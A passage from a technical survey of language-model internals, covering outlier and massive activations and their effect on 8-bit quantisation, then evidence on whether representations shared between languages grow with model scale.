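The number of outlier dimensions never falls as perplexity improves, but it does not always rise with model size. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has two, while a slightly smaller model from Meta that predicts text better has four. This fits the more general argument that a model's loss predicts what it has learned better than its parameter count does.

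The location of the step, at 6.7 billion parameters, is also imprecise. The models on either side of it come from different developers, so they differ in training text and architecture as well as size. Among Meta's models alone, the jump could lie anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Plotting against perplexity instead of size does not fully remove the step, since the share of affected layers still rises from 62% to 100% as perplexity falls from 13.8 to 13.3. With only ten models, it is hard to tell a smooth curve from a moderately steep step.

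The last column is harder to reconcile with a size threshold. Meta's 125-million-parameter model has an outlier with a median magnitude of 23, which is larger than in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Extreme values therefore exist well below the threshold. According to Dettmers and colleagues, in small models they occur only some of the time and only in some layers, whereas in large models a given coordinate is affected in most layers or not at all.

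### Why one extreme value ruins 8-bit rounding

Dettmers and colleagues came across the threshold while trying to make models smaller. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory. The simplest 8-bit method divides the numbers in a block by the largest magnitude among them, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number:

$$q_i=\text{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

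The computer reverses the scaling to recover the approximate values. Suppose a block contains 0.2, −0.9, 1.6 and −3. The largest magnitude is 3, so each whole-number step represents about 0.024. If the block also contains a value of 60, each step represents 0.47.

| Original value | Recovered without the 60 | Recovered with the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.90 | −0.94 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.42 |
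| −3.0 | −3.00 | −2.83 |

Any value below about 0.24 now becomes zero, and larger values lose much of their precision. Giving every token its own scale does not help much in a large model, because nearly every token has an outlier in the same few coordinates.

LLM.int8() multiplies the outlier coordinates in 16-bit precision and everything else in 8-bit. Since outliers make up only about 0.1% of the coordinates, the model still needs only about half the memory it would in 16-bit. With 8-bit precision throughout, the perplexity of Meta's 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 14.59. With LLM.int8(), it stayed at 12.45.

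8-bit rounding can also fail in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. The simple 8-bit method raised the perplexity of Meta's 125-million-parameter model from 25.65 to 87.76, but did little harm to the 1.3-billion-parameter one. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that perplexity rose from 16.0 to 63.4 when they quantised another 125-million-parameter model, with the OPT-125M design.

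Earlier work had also found outliers in small models. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) described them in BERT, a family of models that fill in missing words and have well under a billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues note that this study attributed the outliers to layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector before or after each part of a layer. They also cite Puccetti and colleagues (2022), who linked outliers to how often tokens occur in the training text.

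### Training recipes that suppress outliers

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether large models must have this problem. They worked mainly at Cohere, an AI company, and had noticed that OPT-175B lost a great deal of accuracy under simple quantisation while BLOOM-176B, a model of almost the same size, lost little. The two differ in many ways, so the researchers trained a series of 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and changed only the training settings:

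- Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.
- Gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large updates, was on or off.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, ranged from none to 80%.
- The 16-bit number format was either fp16 or bf16. The bf16 format covers a much wider range of magnitudes.

They then quantised each model to 8 bits and compared its average score on eight tasks with its score beforehand.

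| Training settings | Change in score after quantisation |
|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no clipping | −0.09% |
| Weight decay 0.001, no clipping | −1.36% |
| Weight decay 0.001, with clipping | +0.41% |
| Weight decay 0.01, fp16 format | −1.73% |

Stronger weight decay, gradient clipping and bf16 all made the models more robust to quantisation, while more dropout made them less so. Quantisation would not normally improve a model, so the gain of 0.41% is probably noise and gives a rough idea of how much these figures can vary by chance. The losses of 1.36% and 1.73% are much larger. In one layer the researchers examined closely, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 one.

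Ahmadian and colleagues then used the best combination (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout and bf16) to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest scored 77.3 before quantisation and 77.4 afterwards. OPT-66B, a model of similar size, had lost about 42% when quantised in earlier tests.

None of their fully trained models had any outlier dimensions by the definition in *LLM.int8()*. But when the researchers counted dimensions with values more than four standard deviations above a token's average, they found 55 in their 410-million-parameter model and seven in the one with 6 billion. Neither count was a good guide to how much damage quantisation would do. A simple effect of size would give the larger model more outliers, but it didn't have more under either definition.

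The experiment is strong evidence that a large model can avoid the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues described. It is weaker evidence of how much each setting contributed at the largest scale, because there was no 52-billion-parameter model with the worse settings to compare against. A comparison with OPT-66B can't isolate the effect of the settings, because its training data also differed.

### Why the values fall on particular coordinates

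Little in a transformer's design favours one coordinate of the residual stream over another. If someone rotated the residual stream and adjusted all the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would compute nearly the same output, but a value concentrated in one coordinate would be spread over many. The information the model needs to store therefore doesn't by itself explain why individual coordinates have extreme values.

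Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why outliers align with individual dimensions in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that the 2023 study ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and attributed the alignment to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

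A two-weight example shows why this favours the coordinate axes. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent changes almost only the first weight. Adam's first update changes both weights by about the same amount, which is a move in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, gradient descent makes the same move as before. Adam again takes steps of about equal size along the new axes, but in the original coordinates this is a move in the direction (1, 0). The result of training with Adam therefore depends on which coordinates the network uses.

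He and colleagues tested normalisation and the optimiser in more detail. They used a measure that does not depend on a fixed threshold. If *s*ⱼ is the typical size of coordinate *j* across many tokens and *d* is the width, the measure is

$$\text{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 when all coordinates are the same size and approaches *d* when one coordinate dominates. In models with about 130 million parameters, it rose sharply during training with every type of normalisation tested, including one with no trainable weights. Elhage and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion from a similar experiment.

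Removing normalisation greatly reduced outliers. This would normally make training unstable, so He and colleagues reduced the size of each layer's contribution and controlled the attention scores by other means. At 1.2 billion parameters, the redesigned model matched a standard model's perplexity of 13.9, while its measure of outliers peaked at only about 20. The type of normalisation may therefore matter little, even though having some form of it encourages outliers.

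An optimiser that adapts its steps along combinations of coordinates, instead of to each one separately, also reduced outliers. When He and colleagues combined such an optimiser with their new design in the 125-million-parameter model, 8-bit quantisation raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. *Outlier-Safe Pretraining for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports applying the idea to a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. Adam was replaced with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular coordinates, and the model trained on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

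### From attention to massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "massive activations" for the more extreme values. It counts a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in that layer. These values occur mainly at the first token or at separators such as full stops. They hardly change between texts, so they cannot carry much information about the text.

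The usual explanation starts with attention. An attention head at token *t* gives each earlier token *j* a score *z*, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the tokens' value vectors *v*:

$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{\sum_{k\le t}e^{z_{tk}}},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\,v_j.$$

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that attends to the subject of a verb still has to distribute its attention when there is no verb. If it puts 99% of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A token that regularly receives attention in this way is called an attention sink. The first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it.

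Barbero and colleagues (2025), cited by McClendon and colleagues, explain sinks differently. They argue that attention to the first token keeps the representations of different tokens from mixing too much in deep networks and long texts.

For a sink to work, the attention head must recognise the sink token in any text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations make this possible in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

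The first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore always 1, and the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes nearly any first token towards one particular direction, *s*. An early feed-forward network then responds very strongly to that direction. In Llama 2 7B, its output at an affected coordinate is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2,$$

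where *h̃* is the token's normalised vector and λ is unusually large. A token twice as closely aligned with *s* gets four times the output. In the models tested, at least 98% of the words and word pieces in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

The extreme values then stay in the residual stream until one or a few layers near the end add values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that massive activations first appear in one layer. This held across model sizes and families. In the paper's main example, Qwen3-4B, that layer's feed-forward network produces the extreme values, and the normalisation just before it helps determine how large they become.

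Normalisation turns these values into something the attention heads can use. In current models it usually divides a token's vector by its overall size:

$$\tilde h=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Two first tokens might have the vectors (3000, 1000, 1, −2) and (3000, 1000, −2, 1). They differ only in their last two coordinates, which might hold information about the words. After normalisation, both are very close to (1.90, 0.63, 0, 0), a vector with nearly all of its size in a few coordinates. An attention head can learn to give that vector a high score in any text, so the massive activation acts like a constant built into the model.

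### Why the values become so extreme

This explains why it is useful for a few coordinates to dominate, but not why they grow so large. Multiplying the whole vector by ten does not change the normalised vector that the next layer receives. In the example, reducing the two large values from 3000 and 1000 to 300 and 100 would also barely change the result.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest that the size matters for training instead. During training, a model sends corrections, called gradients, backwards through the same connections that carried information forwards. If *g*ₜ is the gradient at the output of a head for token *t*, the gradient reaching the value vector of token *s* is

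$$\nabla_{v_s}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

If a thousand later tokens each put half of their attention on the first token, half of the gradient from each flows back to it. These gradients add up where they point in similar directions. In models with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens.

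Normalisation scales this gradient during the backward pass, roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the vector, so a vector ten times as large passes back about a tenth of the gradient. Massive activations could therefore protect the earlier layers from excessive updates. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models in which another mechanism reduced the gradients flowing through the value vectors. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations were much weaker. The same happened when the mechanism changed only the backward pass, which is good evidence that the gradients themselves matter.

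Sun and colleagues studied the same question by training 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and settings, mostly on 100 billion tokens. They measured the largest activation and the share of attention heads that use a sink.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 34% | 12,275 |
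| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each part of a layer | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Attention gate that depends on the current text | 10.0 | 5% | 202 |
| No training on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 8% | 42,365 |

Extra normalisation made the largest activation about seven times smaller but did not remove the sinks. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, and a model with neither can predict text just as well. Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of the usual placement of normalisation, which lets very large values build up in the residual stream. Models then use these values to form sinks, but can also form them in other ways when the values are not available.

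This conclusion is compatible with the gradient explanation, since the design determines whether large values can build up and gradients may make them grow. The last row of the table is harder to explain, because only 8% of that model's heads used a sink, yet its largest activation was 11 times the standard one. If gradients at sinks were the only cause, fewer sinks should have led to smaller activations.

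The gated model tests whether sinks are a way for heads to switch off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, which multiplies a head's output by a number calculated from the current token's representation. That number can be close to zero when the head's output isn't needed. With this gating, sinks and massive activations largely disappeared. When Sun and colleagues used gates with fixed values, which cannot respond to the text, more than 40% of the heads still had sinks. According to McClendon and colleagues, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had earlier found that massive activations do not form if the attention layers have their own trainable constants.

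All of these models have about 7 billion parameters, but their largest activations differ by a factor of almost 280. Perplexity does not explain the difference either. The models with the smallest and largest activations in the table have almost the same perplexity, and doubling the training text improved perplexity while halving the largest activation. The smooth relationship that Dettmers and colleagues found between outlier dimensions and perplexity evidently does not extend to the size of massive activations when the training recipe changes.

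### Growth with size and with training

McClendon and colleagues compared Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with three smaller models they trained themselves. They ranked the sink token's coordinates by magnitude and calculated two measures. Separation is the largest magnitude divided by the median. Isolation is the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking, and shows whether a few coordinates stand apart from the rest.

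Suppose two tokens each have seven coordinates, with these magnitudes:

| Magnitudes in order | Separation | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 150, 55, 20, 18, 16, 15 | 20 | 2.8 |
| 400, 350, 300, 20, 18, 16, 15 | 20 | 15 |

The largest value stands out from the median equally for both tokens. Only the second token has a distinct group of extreme coordinates, because the first token's values decrease in steps.

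In Pythia, separation increased with model size, and isolation increased with training at a fixed size. In the 410-million-parameter model, isolation rose from near 1 to about 17 over training. Separation had largely settled after about 10,000 of the 143,000 steps. Between step 16,000 and the end, the three largest coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%, mainly because the other coordinates shrank. A small model and a briefly trained one can therefore both lack a clear group of massive activations, for different reasons.

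Weight decay limits how large activations become. McClendon and colleagues took a small model whose activations were near their peak and continued training it with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant.

They explain the peak as a balance between two forces on the weights that produce an extreme value of size *m*. Weight decay pulls them down in proportion to their size, at a rate λ. The optimiser pushes them up, but less and less as *m* grows. If the push is *c*/*m*, the two forces are equal when

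$$\frac{c}{m}=\lambda m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{\text{peak}}=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}.$$

Making weight decay four times as strong would then halve the peak, which implies an exponent of −0.5. The measured exponents were close to this, between −0.51 and −0.57. But the researchers worked out the form *c*/*m* from those same measurements, so the agreement does not independently confirm the theory. The direction of the effect is well supported, since removing weight decay also tripled the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

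The same measurements support the idea that Adam is involved. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients on the weights behind the largest coordinates were about a hundred times too weak to counteract weight decay, but they were strong enough after Adam rescaled them. The gradients for random coordinates remained close to zero even after rescaling.

Chance largely determines which coordinates become extreme. Three copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed have their largest values at different coordinates: 357, 130 and 966 in the first copy, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The first copy's final top three were already its three largest after about 4,000 training steps. A list of outlier coordinates from one model therefore doesn't help locate them in another, even if both have the same size, design and training text.

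No single coordinate is essential to the attention sink. When McClendon and colleagues removed one of the three largest coordinates from a partly trained Pythia-410M, attention to the sink fell by at most 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, more than the sum of the separate effects. They also found that the reduction in gradients depends on the overall size of the sink token's vector, and the largest coordinate accounts for only part of that size.

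McClendon and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds do not carry over to smaller models, which show the same kind of pattern at lower values. In the 51-million-parameter model they trained, the largest coordinate at one layer reached about 400 times the sink token's median, which is below the factor of 1,000 in the 2024 definition.

### What size contributes

Pythia provides the best evidence that size has an effect of its own, because its models share the same training text and number of training steps. The increase in separation cannot come from a change of developer, as the jump between GPT-J and Meta's model could. It could still come from something else that changes with size, since larger models usually predict text better and often have wider attention heads. Sun and colleagues found that head width matters even when the total capacity of the attention layers stays the same. The largest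 activation was 1,205 with 512 heads of width 8, and 3,818 with 32 heads of width 128.

A poor training recipe also seems to do more harm in larger models. Ahmadian and colleagues first tried different training settings on 410-million-parameter models and saw very little damage from quantisation. They therefore moved to 6-billion-parameter models, where the settings made a clear difference. A developer who tested a recipe only on the smaller models would not have noticed the problem.

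This evidence gives little support to the capacity view. A model with 51 million parameters is large enough to have a few extreme coordinates, and one with 52 billion can lack the outliers that *LLM.int8()* describes. The gradual view fits the small models better, since they have weaker or less regular versions of the same pattern. But a gradual increase with size is not inevitable, because the optimiser, weight decay, normalisation and attention design can all change or largely remove it.

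With the usual training recipe, a larger model probably has extreme values that stand out more and affect more of its layers. To find out how much of this is due to size itself, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with Adam and with an optimiser that does not favour individual coordinates, keeping attention head width fixed. If the extreme values stood out more in larger models only under Adam, the effect of size would depend on the optimiser.

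## Whether representations shared between languages grow with scale

Features shared between languages are a better test than massive activations of whether larger models form more abstract concepts, because massive activations carry almost no information about the text. A model could use one feature for both "small" in English and "petit" in French, or a separate feature for each word. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does. A study of open models with up to 32 billion parameters seems to show the opposite.

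### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced its circuits with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature can contribute to the output of several layers.

The three circuits were very similar. Early features represent small size at the word "small", and middle-layer features represent the request for an antonym at the end of the prompt. Together they activate features for largeness. Other features in the first few layers detect the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French text, and lead the model to answer in that language.

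To test this account, the researchers replaced one part of the circuit at a time:

- With synonym features in place of the antonym features, the model gave a word similar to "small".
- With features for heat in place of those for small size, it gave the opposite of "hot".
- With another language's detection features in place of the original ones, it answered in that language.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the model uses the same representations in all three languages. However, the researchers had to insert the synonym features at six times their normal strength, so these features probably carry only part of the instruction. The answer changed at about four times normal strength in every language.

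The overlap was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified circuit for all three. The method could not fully trace the step from "antonym" to "large", because that step appears to work by changing attention patterns, which the transcoders do not explain.

### Counting shared features

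One circuit can't show how common such sharing is. The researchers therefore took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{features active in both versions}}{\text{features active in at least one version}}.$$

If the two versions each activate 500 features and share 300 of them, the overlap is 300/(500 + 500 − 300), or 0.43. The researchers compared the overlap between versions with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

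Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially when one of the languages was Chinese. Shared spelling is unlikely to explain that result, since Chinese shares few written words with English or French.

Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model, whose name, size and training data it does not give. Two models are too few to show whether sharing rises steadily with size or levels off. The gap may also come from some other difference between them, such as the smaller model having seen less Chinese in training.

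The size of the difference also depends on the measure used. If the smaller model's overlap were 0.20, 167 of 500 features would be shared, compared with 300 in the first example. The larger model's overlap would then be 2.1 times as high, but it would have only 1.8 times as many shared features.

The number of active features also affects the overlap. Suppose a layer's dictionary has 10,000 entries and two unrelated texts each activate 500 of them at random. They will have about 25 in common, an overlap of 0.03. If each text activates 5,000, they will have about 2,500 in common, and the overlap rises to 0.33. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs reveals this problem, but a model with more active features could still score higher without having more abstract ones. A feature also counts as shared even if it is only weakly active at a single word and has no effect on the output.

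The dictionary can also change the result through feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. In the example with 300 shared features, suppose the dictionary splits 100 of them into an English and a French version. Each text still activates 500 features, but only 200 are shared, so overlap falls from 0.43 to 0.25 without any change in the model. The smaller model's dictionary could have had more of these splits if it was larger relative to the number of concepts the model represents.

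The measurement is therefore reasonable evidence that Haiku shares more than one particular smaller model, but weak evidence for a general effect of size.

### Larger open models that separate languages

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense, translated into 10 to 122 languages.

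The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring step to earlier layers, as Yang and colleagues did when they looked for Stevie Wonder's name. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question with that of their English translations:

$$r_\ell=\log\frac{p_\ell(\text{choices in the question's language})}{p_\ell(\text{choices in English})}.$$

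If a layer gives the Spanish choices a probability of 0.02 and the English ones 0.08, *r* is −1.4 and the layer is closer to English. If the probabilities are 0.06 for Spanish and 0.03 for English, *r* is 0.7 and the layer is closer to Spanish.

In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model, the early and last layers favoured the question's language, while the middle layers favoured English. The largest Gemma model favoured the question's language from layer 22 onwards, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar tendency. Lim and colleagues conclude that small models have to work mostly in a shared space close to English, while larger ones have the capacity for a separate subspace for each language.

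A plot of activations along the directions in which they varied most showed a similar contrast. For 50 questions in many languages, the activations for different languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated by language.

Size alone does not determine which pattern appears, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resembled the larger models while the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model resembled the smaller ones. The two families differ in training text and design, and Lim and colleagues note that Qwen's developer tuned its models on instructions in many languages.

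Models often gave worse results in languages where they worked further from English. On the reading test, the correlation between a language's *r* and the consistency of its answers with those in other languages was −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model, −0.2 at 7 billion parameters and zero at 32 billion. Lim and colleagues suggest that a larger model can store and retrieve more knowledge in each language separately. On the common-sense test, though, the correlation was about −0.9 at all three sizes.

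They also tested whether shifting a model's activations towards English changes its answers. For each language, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on English questions and on the same questions in that language, then added this difference to its activations while it answered new questions. This made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, and subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. The method helped larger models less, and in the largest Qwen model it could make answers more consistent but less accurate.

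### How both findings could be true

The overlap measure counts individual features, while the logit lens compares the whole residual stream with the vectors for particular words. A model could share more features between languages and still have a residual stream that is less similar to the vectors for English words.

Suppose the activations for a sentence and its translation each consist of a shared part and a language-specific part, all at right angles to one another. If the shared part has length 3 and each language-specific part has length 1, the cosine similarity is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the language-specific parts grow to length 3, the similarity falls to 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. The shared part has not changed, so a good dictionary should still find the same shared features, but the logit lens would favour the question's language more strongly and a plot would show the languages further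 apart.

The logit lens also can't distinguish a shared representation from an English one. Lim and colleagues treat closeness to English as a sign of a shared space, because earlier work found that such a space lies closest to English. But a fully shared representation could belong to no language and lie further from English words.

The larger models tested were more accurate but gained little in consistency, and even the largest gave answers that depended on the language of the question. This is harder to reconcile with a single store of knowledge that works equally well in every language. Some of the variation could come from how the model reads the question or writes its answer, so the inconsistent answers don't necessarily show that the model stores knowledge separately for each language.

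The two studies also had no models in common, and Anthropic's comparison used whole paragraphs, while the other study measured how models handled answer choices. To find out whether the results really conflict, someone would have to apply both methods to every size in one family of open models.

### Whether models work through English

The same distinction matters for the claim that models translate into English, reason in English and translate back. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence for this claim in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens and found that middle layers predict English words before words in the target language. Schut and colleagues (2025) found a systematic bias towards English representations. Other work has found grammatical features common to several languages.

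In Haiku, the shared features for largeness had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in the other two languages, which relied more on separate features for producing words in each language. English therefore seems to be the default output language, even though the shared features respond to all three languages. A logit lens on such a model could show English words in the middle layers even if the model hadn't translated anything.

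Harrasse and colleagues tested whether sharing requires English by training a 12-layer model only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal amounts. Its features were still most widely shared in the middle layers, peaking at layers 5 and 6, much as in the models whose training data included English. Shared representations can therefore form without a dominant language, although a dominant language may bias them towards itself.

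### Agreement circuits in 29 languages

Grammar provides a different test, because languages mark different distinctions. In Spanish, "I put" is "yo meto" and "you put" is "tú metes", but Swedish uses the same present-tense form for every person. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues looked for the attention heads that select the right verb ending in 29 languages and six models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters.

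They ran the model on a prompt with one pronoun and then on the same prompt with another, and patched the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. If Δ is the score of the first pronoun's ending minus the score of the second's, the effect of a head is approximately

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}.$$

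Suppose Δ is 4 with "yo" and −4 with "tú". If patching one head raises the value for "tú" to −2, that head recovers a quarter of the difference of 8. Repeating this for every head maps where the model handles agreement. The researchers then correlated the maps for different languages within each model.

Among languages that mark agreement, the average correlation was 0.59. Using a broader measure that also works for languages without agreement, Gidi and colleagues found much less similarity between languages with agreement and those without it. English fell in between and became more similar to the languages with agreement when the verb required a form such as "speaks". When the same head mattered in two languages, it usually divided its attention between the pronoun and the rest of the prompt similarly in both.

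The researchers then compared models of different sizes on a smaller set of languages, using five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three from Qwen2 and two from Gemma 2. Similarity rose with size in some families but levelled off or changed only modestly in others. Further training on instructions had no consistent effect.

This is evidence against a general rule that larger models share more, but it concerns one grammatical task that small models can already do. The main analysis excluded prompts that a model got wrong. If the comparison between sizes did too, a small model's score would leave out the verbs it couldn't conjugate, which may be where sharing was weakest. The maps also contain different numbers of heads at different model sizes, so equal correlations may not mean equal amounts of sharing.

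### Limited capacity could push in either direction

On the capacity view, abstract features appear only when a model has room for them, so sharing between languages should increase with size. Lim and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that small models share representations because they lack room for separate ones. Both arguments rely on limited capacity, so neither an increase nor a decrease in sharing would show whether capacity is the cause.

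The second argument depends on how many extra dimensions separate representations need. By the formula from Guo and colleagues, 10,000 features with about 50 active at once fit into about 265 dimensions, ignoring the constant. Separate copies for two languages double the number of features to 20,000. But if each text is in one language, about 50 are still active at once, so the required width rises only to 300. With five languages, it is about 345.

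Limited width alone is thus a fairly weak reason for a model to share features. A limited number of parameters is probably a stronger reason, since the model needs more weights to compute each copy of a feature. Limited training text is another reason, because a model that represents antonyms separately in Finnish has to learn that representation from Finnish text alone, while it can learn a shared one from English text too.

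### Sharing at a fixed size

The extent to which languages share representations in a model can change a great deal during training, even though the model's size stays the same. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared BLOOM-1B after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training, using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several versions of a model. Each dictionary entry refers to the same feature in every version, so they could follow individual features without matching separate dictionaries.

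For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing the correct verb form in each of the three versions, then divided each estimate by the total across all three. A feature for main verbs in English had 78% of its influence at 6 billion training tokens and 7% at 341 billion. A feature for words such as "who" and "that", active in five languages, had about a third of its influence at each stage. Most features shared between languages responded to punctuation early in training, and more abstract ones became common later.

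Bayazit and colleagues also compared the ten most important features for each language. On number agreement, the overlap for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Accuracy barely changed between the last two stages, so it did not reflect the later increase in overlap. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

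The researchers interpret this as language-specific features merging into shared ones, although they observed only that some features lost influence while others gained it. They also approximated the features' effects and examined only one middle layer. Gidi and colleagues found a similar overall increase with a different method. In BLOOM-1.7B, agreement maps for different languages became more alike between training steps 1,000 and 300,000.

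A smaller model that has seen less text, or learned less from the same text, may share less between languages for reasons unrelated to its capacity. This could explain part of the difference between Haiku and the model Anthropic compared it with.

### Changing the mixture of languages

To separate the effects of data from those of size, Harrasse and colleagues trained models with the same architecture on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. For each feature in their transcoders, the researchers calculated the share of its activity in each language, *p*, and scored how evenly it was spread:

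$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l.$$

A feature active in one language scores 0, one split evenly between two scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, which have about 178 million parameters, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, regardless of the mixture. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. As the share of English in the mixture grew, the overlap between features for English and those for the other languages rose from 77% to 84%.

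The pattern was absent from four-layer models with about 69 million parameters, where all layers had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But these models were also trained on translated children's stories instead of web text, and four layers leave little room for a distinct middle section between reading the input and producing the output. The comparison does not show whether the cause is parameter count, depth or data.

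Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested whether translations in the training data help models form shared features. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Sentences paired with their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text.

The four models ended up sharing representations between languages to about the same degree. In each, the correlation between representations of translated sentences peaked at around 0.7, far above the value for mismatched sentences. In the middle layers, nearly 60% of neurons carried almost no information about which language the text was in. Training on paired translations slightly reduced the number of strongly language-specific neurons and may have sped up sharing early in training.

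Leino and Tiedemann also show that a measure of sharing can easily mislead. The cosine similarity between English and Finnish translations was high in the middle layers, but so was the similarity between unrelated sentences, because each model's representations all lay in a small region. Even in an untrained model, translations were more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, perhaps because names are the same in both languages.

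### Similar structure without shared training

Separate models, each trained on only one language, can also develop similar representations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models for nine languages, with different vocabularies and training texts. They measured whether sentences that lie close together in one model also do so in another, using a score from 0 to 1 that stays the same if a model's representations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. For translated sentences, the score averaged 0.78 across the 36 pairs of languages, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences.

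In one study, a single rotation mapped one model's representations onto another's. When the researchers rotated activations from an English model and patched them into a German model that was completing a sentence about a capital city, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. They found similar alignment between models of about a billion parameters from five research groups.

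Earlier explanations of alignment focused on models trained on several languages together. Zhou and colleagues mention shared vocabularies, similar input and, citing Dufter and Schütze (2020), shared parameters. None of these can fully explain why separately trained models align. The content of the texts probably leads models to arrange concepts similarly in every language.

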